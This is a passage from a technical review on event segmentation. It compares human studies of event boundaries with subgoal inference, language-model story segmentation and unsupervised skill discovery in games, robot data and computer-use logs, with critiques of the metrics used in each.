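Newtson introduced the standard task in 1973. Participants watch a film and press a key whenever they judge that one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. For a written story, they can draw a line between two words instead. Experimenters usually don't define "unit", but they may influence its size. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*, for example, participants repeated the task on a practice film of someone building a toy boat until they had marked at least three boundaries.

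To score agreement, researchers divide the film into one-second bins and calculate the proportion of people who pressed the key in each. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* correlates each person's key presses with these proportions, then rescales the result so that 0 is the lowest correlation possible with that person's number of presses and 1 is the highest.

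Suppose ten people watch the corridor walk. Nine mark a boundary at the door, four mark one at the key as she first passes it, and nobody marks anything else. With one bin for each gap between moves, marking only the door gives a correlation of 0.91 with the group, and marking both places gives 0.92. After rescaling, both score exactly 1, while marking only the key scores 0.44. The score measures whether people choose popular places for their boundaries, so it can't be used to decide whether taking the key should count as a separate event.

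People seem to divide activity into events without being asked. In *Human Brain Activity Time-Locked to Narrative Event Boundaries*, participants read stories in a brain scanner and later marked the boundaries between events. During the first reading, activity in several brain regions briefly increased at the points they later marked.

*Episodes, events, and models* credits Newtson and his colleagues with the idea that some boundaries are sharper than others. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* supports this with the finding that people gave higher strength ratings to film boundaries that more viewers in a separate group had marked. The proportion of viewers who mark a boundary differs from the probability of an intention in a switching-reward model. A probability of 0.4 represents uncertainty about the current goal, whereas 40 per cent of viewers may mark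 a boundary with complete confidence.

### Small events inside large ones

Researchers often ask participants to mark the largest meaningful units (coarse events) in one condition and the smallest (fine events) in another. In *IBES*, which describes a tool for creating instructions, participants divided one film into an average of 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine events, and another into 6.1 coarse or 18.1 fine events. Zacks, Tversky and Iyer found in 2001 that fine events tend to nest within coarse ones, so the end of a coarse event is usually also the end of a fine one. The boundaries line up even when different people mark the two levels.

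Feature films show a similar pattern. In *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema*, viewers marked large story units in written outlines of films and placed more boundaries at scene breaks than within scenes.

Most methods in earlier sections produce a single list of segments, which could agree well with people's fine events but poorly with their coarse ones. Because fine events nest within coarse ones, a better test is to gradually reduce the penalty on extra segments and check whether the boundaries of coarse events appear before those of fine events.

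### Changes of goal, place and movement

*Perceiving Narrated Events* (Speer, Zacks and Reynolds, 2004) tested which changes in a story coincide with event boundaries. The researchers took excerpts from a detailed record of a seven-year-old boy's day in the 1940s and coded every clause for changes in time, place, characters, goals, causes and the objects that characters were handling. Thirty-two people listened to the stories and 32 others read them. In both groups, the boundaries of large units were related to changes in characters, places, goals and causes, while those of small units were more strongly related to changes in how characters handled objects.

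A recording of a robot's gripper and the objects around it might therefore be enough to find many fine events. Coarse events depend more on goals, which a method would have to infer.

The same researchers compared text with film in *Segmentation in Reading and Film Comprehension* (2009). In both, boundaries were related to changes in characters, places, objects and goals. This doesn't show that changes of goal cause people to perceive boundaries, because several of these features usually change together. A person who finishes washing up, for instance, also puts down the sponge and walks away.

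In *The role of character goals and changes in body position*, Kopatich, Feller and colleagues (2019) used captioned picture stories to separate goals from movement. In one story, a student sits at a computer writing a psychology paper. The critical picture shows him either still sitting there or standing by the printer. Its caption says either that he is printing the paper or that he has remembered he must print a plane ticket.

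The researchers fitted a statistical model to the responses of 88 participants. Its coefficients imply these probabilities of marking a boundary at the critical picture, for a typical participant and story:

| | Same body position | New body position |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal | 23% | 25% |
| New goal | 51% | 50% |

The same picture of a man beside a printer could therefore begin a new event or continue the old one, depending on the caption. A method that observed only his position could not tell which. If a goal doesn't show in the person's actions, a verbal account can mark an event boundary that the demonstration lacks.

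Body position mattered more when the researchers analysed every picture after the first in each story. A change of position multiplied the odds of a boundary by 2.3, compared with 1.7 for an event with no cause in the story so far and 1.3 for a change of place and time. However, changes of position and place often occurred together (correlation 0.79), and this analysis had no separate measure of goals. Kopatich and colleagues suggest that when the captions did not state a goal, viewers may have inferred a new one from the character's movement, which is much the same inference that IRL makes.

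In a film study by Magliano and Zacks, viewers were less likely to perceive an event boundary when a character moved to a new place in pursuit of the same goal. This result favours segmenting by reward over segmenting by location, at least in films with a clear plot.

### Beginnings, endings and surprises

People also agree more about when an action ends than about when it begins. In *A Goal Bias in Action*, Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017) asked ten figure skating trainers to name the actions in a silent recording of Michelle Kwan's short programme at the 1998 Olympics and mark the frames where each began and ended. The trainers could rewind as often as they liked, and their timings agreed more closely for the endings.

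In a second study, experts and novices pressed a key at each boundary while watching the film. Their boundaries also aligned better with the endings than with the beginnings. This suggests that a subgoal method's estimate of when an agent reached a goal should match human judgements better than its estimate of when the agent started pursuing it. The evidence for the mice's water segments has the same asymmetry.

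Levine and colleagues expected the alignment to weaken when novices watched the film in reverse, but it persisted. They interpret this as evidence that viewers are sensitive to the skater's intentions even when the usual movement cues are disrupted. However, a reversed film still has its stops, turns and changes of speed at the same points in the routine, so viewers could have kept relying on movement.

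Expertise also affects where people see boundaries. In the skating study, experts' boundaries matched the trainers' beginnings and endings better than novices' did. Having seen the routine before made no difference. Levine and colleagues cite another study in which expert dancers marked fewer boundaries in a dance than non-dancers. However, Zacks, Tversky and Iyer found no effect of expertise when people watched someone assemble a saxophone. Researchers therefore need to decide whose events a method should recover, particularly for specialised tasks such as surgery.

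Event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007, is one explanation for all of these findings. According to the theory, people constantly predict what will happen next and perceive a boundary when their predictions fail. Once someone has put soap on a sponge and picked up a dirty dish, it is easy to predict that she will wash it. Her next action is harder to predict after she has washed it, because she might pick up another dish or leave the kitchen. Changes of goal, place or movement can all make the next action harder to predict, so any of them could produce a boundary.

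Palacios (2025) points out in *Situational Dimensions drive Event Boundaries* that the theory has difficulty with predictable routines, such as making coffee every morning. People can still distinguish grinding the beans from pouring the water, even when nothing surprises them. IRL avoids this problem in principle, because a goal can change whether or not an observer expects it to.

### Comparing a subgoal model with people

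*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* describes 2008 work by Baldwin and colleagues showing that people can also use statistical patterns to divide unfamiliar action sequences into events. For example, if a grasp almost always follows a reach, but many different actions follow a grasp, people are likely to place a boundary after the grasp. They don't need to know the actor's goals to do this, but the patterns may not transfer to a room with a different layout.

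In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum tested whether people instead infer subgoals by assuming that others act efficiently. They showed 29 adults the paths of workers in a simulated warehouse. Each job had a known destination and one or two hidden lists of items to deliver there. The warehouse held nine items in three rows, and a list could include at most one item from each row. On every trip, the worker followed one of the lists. Workers could also pick up extra items, but only if this added no steps to the route.

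For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and inferred how many lists the job had and which items were on them. Sometimes a worker detoured to reach an item, which was strong evidence that it was on the list. In harder cases, every item lay on a shortest path to the destination, so a single trip gave no direct evidence that the worker had wanted any of them.

The model treats the items on a list as subgoals that the worker must reach in order. Each step subtracts 2 points, and reaching the destination after all the subgoals adds 100. The model uses the Boltzmann policy to calculate the probability of a path under each possible list, and a Chinese restaurant process to group paths that share a list. With $\beta = 6$, needless steps are so improbable that the model treats nearly every detour as deliberate.

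When an item lies on a shortest path, the model judges whether it is on the worker's list by how unlikely her repeated passes would be by chance. Suppose half of the shortest routes to the destination pass item 5. If she chose among them at random, the probability of passing item 5 on all eight trips would be $0.5^8$, or one in 256. If item 5 were on the list, she would pass it every time. Repetition is informative here because the warehouse, unlike the corridor, has many equally short routes.

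Nakahashi and colleagues compared the proportion of participants who chose each list with the probability the model gave it. They also tested three simpler models:

| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Looks for lists that several paths could share | 0.973 |
| Independent | Uses the same planning model, but interprets each path separately | 0.644 |
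| Copy | Assumes that every item on a path was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts how many paths pass all the items on a list | 0.267 |

In one job, every path passed item 5 and at least one other item. Participants and the full model assigned the highest probability to a list containing only item 5, while the other models inferred more lists than the paths required. In another job, participants and the full model correctly inferred two single-item lists, even though every path was an efficient route to the destination.

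The large gap between the full and independent models is the most convincing part of the result. The two differ only in whether they combine evidence across paths, so the gap suggests that people combine it too. The correlation of 0.973 is harder to interpret by itself. Each job has 63 possible lists, most of them implausible, so a model can get a high correlation partly by rejecting lists that nobody would choose. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the model's parameters.

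Participants had learned the rules of the warehouse beforehand and knew that each job had a set of lists. They didn't mark boundaries or describe the paths in their own words. The experiment therefore shows that when people already know which subgoals are possible, they infer them much as the model does, but not that they would divide an unfamiliar activity the same way.

The researchers also used the model to guide a simulated helper that fetched items for a worker. After observing a few paths, the helper performed almost as well as one given the true lists and more reliably than helpers using the simpler models.

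### Dividing stories with language models

Collecting event boundaries from people for a long story is expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can produce them. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-3 to copy a story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its boundaries with a human consensus derived from the moments when many listeners pressed a key.

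The main measure was the Hamming distance, the proportion of sentence breaks that one segmentation marks as a boundary and the other does not. For "Pieman", a seven-and-a-half-minute story, GPT-3's average distance from the consensus was 0.261, compared with 0.281 for individual listeners. When people heard the story again, their average improved to 0.252 and the difference from GPT-3 was no longer significant. For a 30-minute podcast, the distances were 0.249 for GPT-3 and 0.302 for people.

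GPT-3 was therefore closer to the consensus than the average person, but a segmentation with no boundaries would have been closer than either. The distances reported for "Pieman" are multiples of 1/94, which implies that the story has 94 sentence breaks. The consensus from the first hearing had 19 boundaries, so a segmentation with none would have a distance of 19/94, or 0.20. Listeners marked between 3 and 86 boundaries, and those who marked many could end up far from the consensus even if they had found all its boundaries.

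Counting matches is more informative. In its main run, GPT-3 marked 23 boundaries in "Pieman" and had a distance of 0.255 from the first consensus. These figures imply that it matched nine of the 19 consensus boundaries, whereas random placement would match between four and five. Michelmann and colleagues also tested the agreement by shuffling the order of the sentences, and found that it was better than chance. GPT-3's boundaries clearly reflected something about the events people perceive, but they left out about half of the consensus boundaries.

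It also tended to divide stories too finely. For "Tunnel Under the World", a 25-minute radio play, it found 139 events, compared with 30 in the human consensus. Asking for "long" events reduced the number to 76. The researchers compared the probability of a new line at each moment with the proportion of people pressing the key. The correlation reached 0.372 for "Pieman" but only about 0.1 for the podcast.

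In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 on three extracts from Trevor Noah's memoir, each about 1,500 words long. Twenty people marked the large events in each extract, and each model divided each extract 20 times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The researchers used the correlation method, without rescaling, to measure agreement, and compared each reader with the average of the other readers.

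At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4 marked about as many boundaries as people did, and readers generally agreed better with its average than with one another. LLaMA 3.0 marked too many boundaries and agreed with readers less closely. The boundaries that GPT-4 shared with people were ones that more readers had chosen, so it was finding the more prominent events.

Another comparison is weaker evidence for GPT-4. Panela and colleagues repeatedly split the readers into two groups of ten and compared the first group with the second and with ten runs of GPT-4. At the lower temperatures, GPT-4 shared a larger proportion of boundaries with the first group than the second group did. However, this proportion is the number of shared boundaries divided by the length of the shorter list. Ten readers mark many places that nobody else chooses, whereas ten runs at a low temperature mostly repeat the same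 boundaries, so GPT-4's shorter list could produce a higher proportion even if its boundaries were no better.

Eleven other people then rated marks at GPT-4's boundaries and near the middle of its events, without knowing which were which. On average, they were confident that the marks at GPT-4's boundaries were real boundaries. Their ratings for the marks near the middle of events averaged close to zero, so as a group they did not clearly reject those marks.

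Newer models may match people's event boundaries more closely, but that would not show that the boundaries match changes of reward. These experiments used only stories, with no record of the characters' states and actions, and the storytellers had already decided what to mention. A language model would probably divide "she took the key, checked the door and went to the shelf" into three events, and it would find the same three if she had picked up the key absent-mindedly. To test whether event boundaries match changes of reward, researchers would need to record people whose goals they had assigned and obtain a separate verbal account of what those people did.

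## How recovered segments compare with named steps

Large benchmarks for robots, video games and computer use contain recordings in which every moment belongs to a named step, such as "collect wood" or "edit document". People, programs or vision-language models (language models that also accept images) supply the names. Researchers can run a segmentation method without giving it these names, then measure how closely its segments match the named steps.

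### Scoring boundaries and overlap

Some measures compare boundaries. Precision, $P$, is the proportion of recovered boundaries that match a labelled one, and recall, $R$, is the proportion of labelled boundaries that the method found. Boundary F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Researchers often count a recovered boundary as correct if it falls within a tolerance window around a labelled boundary, for example one move either side. A wide window makes chance matches common. If named steps last ten moves on average, a window of two moves either side covers about half of all possible positions. Each labelled boundary should also be matched only once, because otherwise several recovered boundaries near it could all count as correct.

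Other measures compare whole segments. The intersection over union (IoU) of a recovered segment and a labelled one is the number of moments in both divided by the number in either. Segment F1 counts a recovered segment as correct if its IoU with a labelled segment of the same name passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

Recovered segments have numbers instead of names, so researchers have to pair each number with a named step before calculating overlap. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap. Researchers can find a new pairing for each recording or use one for the whole dataset. If skill 3 covers collecting wood in one recording and collecting stone in the next, both would count as matches with separate pairings, but only one could with a single pairing.

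For example, a robot arm might put a cup on the shelf in moves 1 to 20 and a bowl in the sink in moves 21 to 40. A person labels the recording with those two steps, which gives one boundary, after move 20. A segmentation method divides the cup step into approach (six moves), grasp (three), carry (eight) and release (three), then finds the same four phases for the bowl. This gives seven boundaries, after moves 6, 9, 17, 20, 26, 29 and 37. If boundaries match when they are within one move of each other, recall is 1, precision is 1/7 and F1 is 0.25.

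The overlap scores are low too. Carrying, the longest phase, fills only eight of the 20 moves in "put the cup on the shelf", an IoU of 0.4. No segment passes the threshold, so segment F1 is zero. The best pairing matches "carry" with one named step and "approach" with the other, and labels 14 of the 40 moves correctly.

This segmentation is finer than the labels, but it is hard to point to a mistake in it. If the person had labelled all the phases and the method had found only the change from cup to bowl, precision would be 1, recall would be 1/7 and F1 would again be 0.25. F1 alone therefore does not show whether a method divides too finely or too coarsely, so papers need to report precision and recall as well.

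A method could get perfect recall by placing a boundary in all 39 gaps, so perfect recall isn't enough either. There is stronger evidence that the extra boundaries are real if they recur at corresponding points in other recordings and nest inside the named steps, as the fine events people perceive nest inside coarse ones.

### Skills in Craftax and Minecraft

The broadest of these comparisons comes from Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. They tested their method, HiSD, on Minecraft and on Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game in which the player also gathers resources and makes tools. HiSD uses only images of the game:

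1. It converts each image into a list of numerical features.
2. It assigns each image to one of $K$ skills by visual similarity, with a penalty for giving nearby images different skills. A recording may repeat skills or omit them.
3. It writes each recording as a sequence of skills, ignoring how long each one lasted. Wherever the same two skills follow each other more than once in the dataset, it replaces the pair with a new symbol. Repeating this builds a tree of routines, so "collect wood, make workbench" might become one branch.

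The researchers compared HiSD with two established methods. CompILE (2019) uses a neural network that compresses and reconstructs demonstrations to infer a skill and a duration for each segment. The Ordered Memory Policy Network (OMPN, 2021) learns a hierarchy whose depth the analyst sets beforehand. Both also received the recorded actions and the correct order of the steps, and CompILE received the number of segments. All three methods received the maximum number of skills.

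A program produced the labels by checking when the player's inventory changed and which objects the player had used. Each task had 500 recordings. The table gives mean IoU as a percentage, averaged over the two ways of pairing skills with names:

| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: wood and stone, twice each, in any order | 63 | 75 | 76 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66 | 30 | 45 |
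| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 59 | 27 | 32 |
| Craftax: six different goals | 62 | 49 | 56 |
| Minecraft: two blocks of stone, 44 step names | 31 | 14 | 6 |
| Minecraft: the same recordings, 14 broader names | 38 | 14 | 6 |

HiSD did best on the longer tasks, despite having less information than the older methods. The older methods did better on the simplest task, where CompILE's segment F1 was 100 per cent when recovered segments were paired with named steps separately for each recording. On the task with six goals, the confidence intervals for HiSD and CompILE overlap, so it is uncertain which did better.

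The Minecraft comparison may also put the older methods at a disadvantage. They need a list of distinct actions, so the researchers converted the keyboard and mouse inputs into 2,385 actions, many of which must have been rare.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. With 44 names and a separate pairing for each recording, OMPN named 54 per cent of the Minecraft images correctly, and HiSD 38 per cent. But HiSD had the higher mean IoU, at 49 per cent compared with 21 per cent for OMPN. A method can name many images correctly by recognising a few long, common steps, but missing the short ones lowers its mean IoU.

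HiSD's score on these recordings fell from 49 to 12 per cent when Harvey and colleagues used one pairing of skill numbers with named steps for the whole dataset. Many of its segments matched named steps within a recording, but the same skill number was often assigned to something else in another. A name learned for a skill number from one demonstration would therefore often be wrong in the next.

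HiSD works best when the number of skills, $K$, matches the number of names in the labels, so the researchers partly determined the granularity of the segments by supplying $K$. This is a reasonable way to compare methods on equal terms, but an analyst with unlabelled recordings wouldn't know that number.

The trees of routines were less consistent than the segments. When every player followed the same order of steps to make a stone pickaxe, the labels produced one tree for all 500 recordings, HiSD produced 36 and OMPN produced 500. In Minecraft, HiSD produced a different tree for every recording, while the 14 broader labels produced 151 trees. The tree-building procedure treats two sequences as different even if they differ by a single mistaken segment, so small segmentation errors cause large differences between trees.

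### Boundaries where prediction fails

Event segmentation theory holds that people perceive a boundary between events when their predictions fail. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm for segmenting Minecraft recordings. A neural network predicts the player's next action from the images so far. When the prediction error exceeds its average since the last boundary by a set amount, the algorithm places a new boundary and clears the network's memory.

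The paper proves that prediction error separates changes of skill from continuations, assuming that players rarely change skill, usually choose actions that are highly probable under their current skill, and begin a new skill with an action that would have been improbable under the old one. The last assumption fails when the corridor walker's goal changes from the key to the door. Deng and colleagues accept that the algorithm will miss such a change until the player takes a distinctive action.

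A very good predictor could cause the opposite problem. If every walker in the training data turned round at the door, the network would learn to predict the turn, and the clearest boundary in the corridor would no longer be surprising.

The paper also tried adding boundaries from the game's own log, for instance when a player finishes chopping wood and then makes a table. It notes that prediction error alone can miss the making of an item, which doesn't involve an abrupt change in mouse movement. The segments from the log and those from prediction error had similar length distributions, which the paper considers indirect evidence that the prediction-error segments are meaningful. But two segmentations can have the same lengths and different boundaries, so a boundary F1 between them would have been more informative.

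*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a related signal on robot data. Its method, LOKI, first divides the data coarsely, using a label for each recording's overall task. Within those divisions, it marks possible boundaries where a network's error in reconstructing the robot's movements suddenly rises. This produces too many boundaries, often several while the robot opens a microwave. LOKI then groups similar segments and removes a boundary if the segments on either side belong to the same group. It repeats this until the boundaries stop changing or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

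The researchers applied LOKI to 71 successful recordings of a simulated arm doing four-step kitchen tasks. In their plots, the merged segments follow the labelled steps much more closely than the initial segments do. They also report an accuracy of 93.7 per cent within four time steps of a boundary, but this measures a classifier that decides when the robot should end a skill, not the segmentation. Most moments are far from any boundary, so a classifier that never ended a skill could also have high accuracy.

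In its final stage, LOKI requires all recordings of a task to have the same sequence of skills, which can restore a boundary it missed in one of them. This helps when everyone follows the same procedure. But if one demonstrator skipped a step, LOKI could insert it anyway, and the result would describe the usual way of doing the task instead of what that person did.

In *Hierarchical Latent Action Model*, Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026) place boundaries where the kind of motion between video frames changes. In their example, separate segments cover moving towards a bowl, picking it up, and putting it down at the target. A person could easily name these segments, but one example can't show how often the boundaries fall in such sensible places. The training objective also controls the average segment length, so the granularity doesn't come from the data alone.

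### Boundaries in computer-use logs

Logs of people or software agents using a computer record clicks, typing and scrolling, so they resemble demonstrations made of primitive actions. Hao and Li (2026), in *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, tried to extract reusable skills from such logs. Their detector represents each action with 15 numbers, which encode features such as its type, screen position and the length of any text, and places a boundary between successive actions that differ by more than a threshold.

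On 2,000 synthetic office workflows, boundary precision was 0.419, recall was 0.803 and F1 was 0.538. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.55, so the reported F1 is probably an average over individual recordings. The detector found most changes of skill but added many boundaries within skills, because people click before they type and move between distant parts of the screen while doing one thing. The cup example has the same pattern, but these results are less extreme.

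The result is better than indiscriminate cutting. The dataset has 8,290 labelled segments and 40,774 actions, so roughly one in six gaps between actions is a real boundary. Placing a boundary in every gap would have an F1 of about 0.28 if matches had to be exact.

The threshold did not transfer to another dataset. On recordings of people's map searches from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the same threshold gave a precision of 1.000 but a recall of only 0.100, and F1 fell to 0.119. With a threshold chosen using the WebArena labels, F1 rose to 0.851. The boundaries could therefore be detected from the actions, but Hao and Li needed labelled examples to set the threshold. An analyst with only unlabelled logs could get segments that were much too fine in one application and much too coarse in another.

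After segmentation, the researchers grouped segments by the mixture of actions they contained. In five of the eight groups, at least 95 per cent of segments had the same skill label. For example, one group contained copying and pasting between applications, and another contained selecting, formatting and saving text. The five groups were easy to recognise, but they held only 40 per cent of all segments. Two large groups of clicking, typing and scrolling held another 57 per cent, and the most common skill label covered just 28 per cent of segments in one and 46 per cent in the other.

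The group sizes add up to the 8,290 labeled segments, which suggests that the researchers calculated these percentages from those segments rather than the detector's. If so, the percentages show that some skills have distinctive actions, but not that the whole procedure would recover those skills from an undivided log.

### Skills without rewards

HiSD and the boundary detectors recover skills, or recurring patterns of behaviour, without inferring the demonstrator's goals. This matters in Minecraft, where walking towards a tree and walking towards a rock look the same from the player's point of view but serve different goals. Harvey and colleagues report that HiSD uses the surrounding images to assign such walks sensibly. However, walking makes up only about 6 per cent of the images, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how often HiSD gets these walks right.

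An IRL method would instead infer the destination that makes the whole walk efficient. One obvious candidate is Nonparametric Bayesian Reward Segmentation, a 2015 method that infers the number of skills from the data. Harvey and colleagues discuss it as earlier work but leave it out of their comparison, noting that such methods usually require rewards, recorded actions and interaction with the environment.

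Two of the IRL studies described so far come closest to this kind of scoring. Ke and colleagues ran a test on a simulated agent with known goals, and Šošić and colleagues compared their results with human labels for a robot's subgoals. Neither group scored boundaries against named steps.

The Craftax recordings would suit a direct comparison because a planning program produced them. Researchers could record the planner's current target along with the inventory-based labels and score every method against both. If a switching-reward method matched the targets better while HiSD matched the labels better, that would be evidence that the two approaches recover different things. The difference may be small, since the planner probably picks a new target as soon as it has collected the old one. The software agent in the Minecraft recordings wanders and repeats itself, so its goals and inventory are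 more likely to change at different times, but its goals are also harder to know.

### Vision-language models as annotators

Labelling by hand is slow, so robotics researchers increasingly ask vision-language models to do it. Their instructions must specify how finely to divide the recordings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, used Qwen3.6-27B to divide and label about 60,000 hours of robot recordings and first-person videos of people. The model treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as one step. It adds a boundary only when the object changes, the type of action changes, or a sustained pause marks the start of a new sub-goal.

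The model must also choose each step's action from 18 labels. Fifteen are manipulations such as "move", "pour" and "fold", and the other three cover moving an empty gripper ("transit"), keeping still and any other action. A separate field names the object.

These rules would probably divide the cup and bowl recording into "transit, move cup, transit, move bowl", with boundaries after moves 6, 20 and 26. Measured against the person's two steps, precision would rise from 1/7 to 1/3 and F1 from 0.25 to 0.5. F1 would double because the rules divide the activity more like the person does, even though the recording and the evidence about the robot's goals are the same.

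Anyone can read an explicit rule like this and disagree with it, whereas in the unsupervised methods the granularity is hidden in a threshold, a penalty or a value of $K$. But the model may still apply the rule incorrectly, and the clause about pauses requires the model to judge whether the robot has a new goal, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Robot recordings contain information that is difficult to see in a video, such as joint angles and whether the gripper is closed. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata, 2025) tested whether adding this information changes how OpenAI's GPT-4V divides a task. The study used 22 recordings of a simulated arm opening a door or moving a cereal box. GPT-4V wrote a caption for every twentieth frame, and a second program placed a boundary wherever two successive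 captions differed too much in meaning.

With the joint and gripper data, the captions included directions and positions more often, and the method found more boundaries, particularly where the gripper opened or closed. The researchers judged that these boundaries agreed with human intuition, but they did not score them against human labels. The cup example shows that finer division isn't necessarily better. Suzuki and colleagues also found that setting the threshold too high made the boundaries harder to interpret.

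The method also made some mistakes because of how the captions were worded. Two sentences can describe the same action differently, and the method may treat the change in wording as a change of step. A person narrating an activity could cause the same error by saying "now I'm lifting it" and then "up it goes".

*Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* (Kang, Tamarkin and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' labels with human labels on recordings of a robot arm unplugging electrical connectors. The test covered 694 moments from ten recordings and four types of connector. Larger models were generally more accurate, and the researchers chose GPT-5 for labelling because it did best. Accuracy improved substantially when they gave the models a written summary of the forces on the arm, the width of the gripper and the arm's position and movement.

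The improvement is plausible because the force on the arm shows whether a plug is stuck or has come loose, which a camera may miss. Moments from the same recording are closely related, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of moments. The researchers also supplied the list of possible steps, so the model only had to recognise each step, which is easier than deciding what the steps are. Accuracy over moments is also a poor measure of exact boundary timing, because a label that changes a few moments late is wrong only for those moments.

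### Putting the segments to use

Segments that differ from the labels might still be useful, and named steps might be a poor way to train a robot. Several of these projects therefore trained new policies on their segments. Deng and colleagues took two Minecraft agents that had learned from clips of fixed or random length and retrained them on segments from their prediction-error method. They report average improvements of 63.7 and 52.1 per cent.

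These are averages of relative improvements, which are large for tasks the agents rarely completed before. In absolute terms, the first agent's mean success rate rose from about 53 to 70 per cent on the nine tasks with success rates, and the second agent's rose from about 41 to 54 per cent on all twelve.

For the first agent, the researchers also compared ways of setting segment boundaries. On their combined score, fixed-length clips reached 64.2, boundaries from the game's event log 87.4, boundaries from prediction error 91.8, and the two combined 93.3. The log records events that a player could name, such as mining a block, so named events were almost as useful as surprising actions. Combining them added little, which suggests that they largely provide the same benefit. The combination did worse on some tasks, perhaps because boundaries a few steps apart left fragments too short to be useful.

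Harvey and colleagues compared the skills HiSD recovered with labelled ones by turning each skill into an option and training a learner to choose among the options. In Craftax, where HiSD's segments were fairly accurate, the task was to make a wooden pickaxe. With at least 350 recordings that included actions, the learner did as well with HiSD's hierarchy as with the labelled one. In Minecraft, where the segments were less accurate, the learner had to collect a log. It succeeded half the time with HiSD's hierarchy and every time with the labelled one.

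Gains from a hierarchical system don't always come from its segments. Kim and colleagues' system reached a 94 per cent success rate on a set of long simulated robot tasks after training on videos of people. A policy with no hierarchy reached 91 per cent with the same kind of video training, while the hierarchical policy reached only 67 per cent without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the videos. Kang and colleagues report that their disassembly system succeeded 35 percentage points more often than a standard policy, but it also used a new way of connecting words with objects, so the figure doesn't isolate the value of the step labels.

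For computer use, Hao and Li's results are mostly negative. They wanted to turn their groups of segments into written skill files that an agent could follow, and they trained a language model to predict the sequence of skills in a task. Training raised its accuracy on the office workflows from 18.5 to 20.5 per cent, but always guessing the most common skill was right 34.9 per cent of the time. On WebArena, training reduced its accuracy from 55.8 to 44.2 per cent.

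Hao and Li suggest that one cause is their summary of each segment, which records how often each action occurs but not the order. "Copy, switch window, paste" and "paste, switch window, copy" would have the same summary. A person reading the name "transfer data" would automatically supply the right order, so a group of segments can be easy to name and still lack the order an agent needs to carry out the step.

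All these experiments test policies, so they don't show whether named steps help with inferring rewards. To test that, researchers could divide the same demonstrations into named steps, recovered segments or fixed-length clips, and fit one reward to each piece. They could then change the environment and compare how well agents trained on those rewards complete the task. The fixed-length clips are an important control because extra rewards can improve the fit even when the boundaries are arbitrary.

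## Learning subgoals from demonstrations paired with instructions

Nothing in the record of the corridor walk supports treating the key as a subgoal, so methods that use only the demonstration leave it out. A description such as "take key, check door, go to shelf" can supply this missing subgoal. If the analyst trusts the description, it settles the number of steps and their order, but the analyst still has to work out what each name refers to and when each step ended.

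Luo and colleagues address both questions together with a method called rational subgoals. For each step name $o$, the method trains a classifier $G_o$, a neural network that estimates the probability that the step's goal holds in a given state. A classifier is more flexible than a reward at a single state, because a condition such as "has wood" can hold in thousands of states.

### From a description to a score

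The descriptions use a small formal language with three connectives: "then", "or" and "and". The method turns each description into a finite state machine, a set of nodes joined by arrows. A node represents the step that the agent is currently trying to complete, and an arrow is a permitted move from one step to another. "Then" becomes an arrow from one step to the next. "Or" adds alternative routes, so with "collect wood or mine gold, then craft boat" the demonstration shows which of the first two happened. "And" allows the steps in any order, which takes four nodes for two steps, 12 for three and 5,120 for ten.

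The agent's situation now has two parts, the state $s$ and the node $v$. A primitive action changes the state and costs 0.1 in the grid experiments. A change from node $v$ to node $v'$ leaves the world as it was and costs

$$-\lambda\,\big[\log G_v(s) + \log\{1 - G_{v'}(s)\}\big].$$

The first term penalizes leaving a step before achieving it, and the second penalizes starting a step whose goal already holds. Luo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so leaving a step when its classifier gives 0.9 adds about the same penalty as one move, while leaving when the classifier gives 0.1 adds the same penalty as 23 moves.

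The rationality score is the Boltzmann policy again, with costs in place of values:

$$\mathrm{Rat}(s,v,a) = \frac{\exp\{-\alpha J(s,v,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{-\alpha J(s,v,a')\}}.$$

Here $J$ is the lowest total cost of finishing everything left in the description after taking action $a$, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ did earlier. The published formula for $J$ takes a maximum over later actions, but it should take a minimum because $J$ is a cost. The method estimates $J$ with A\*, a search algorithm that extends the most promising partial plans first.

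The score of a demonstration under a description is the sum of the log rationality scores and the terms for each change of node, for the assignment of steps to nodes that maximizes this sum. Training adjusts the classifiers by gradient descent to raise this score across all the demonstrations, so it learns the boundaries and the meanings of the names together.

### Placing the boundaries

A recording of 200 moves with five steps in a known order has about 63 million possible segmentations. Dynamic programming avoids scoring them all by working backwards through the recording and storing, for each move and each step, only the best possible score for the rest of the recording. The resulting table has about 1,000 entries.

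The corridor walk is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the classifiers have already learned their landmarks, so each gives 0.9 at its own cell and 0.1 everywhere else. As before, the walker moves towards her current landmark with probability 0.9. Every imperfection then divides the score by nine, and it is enough to count penalties:

- one for each move away from the current landmark;
- one for leaving a step, or finishing the walk, anywhere but at the current landmark;
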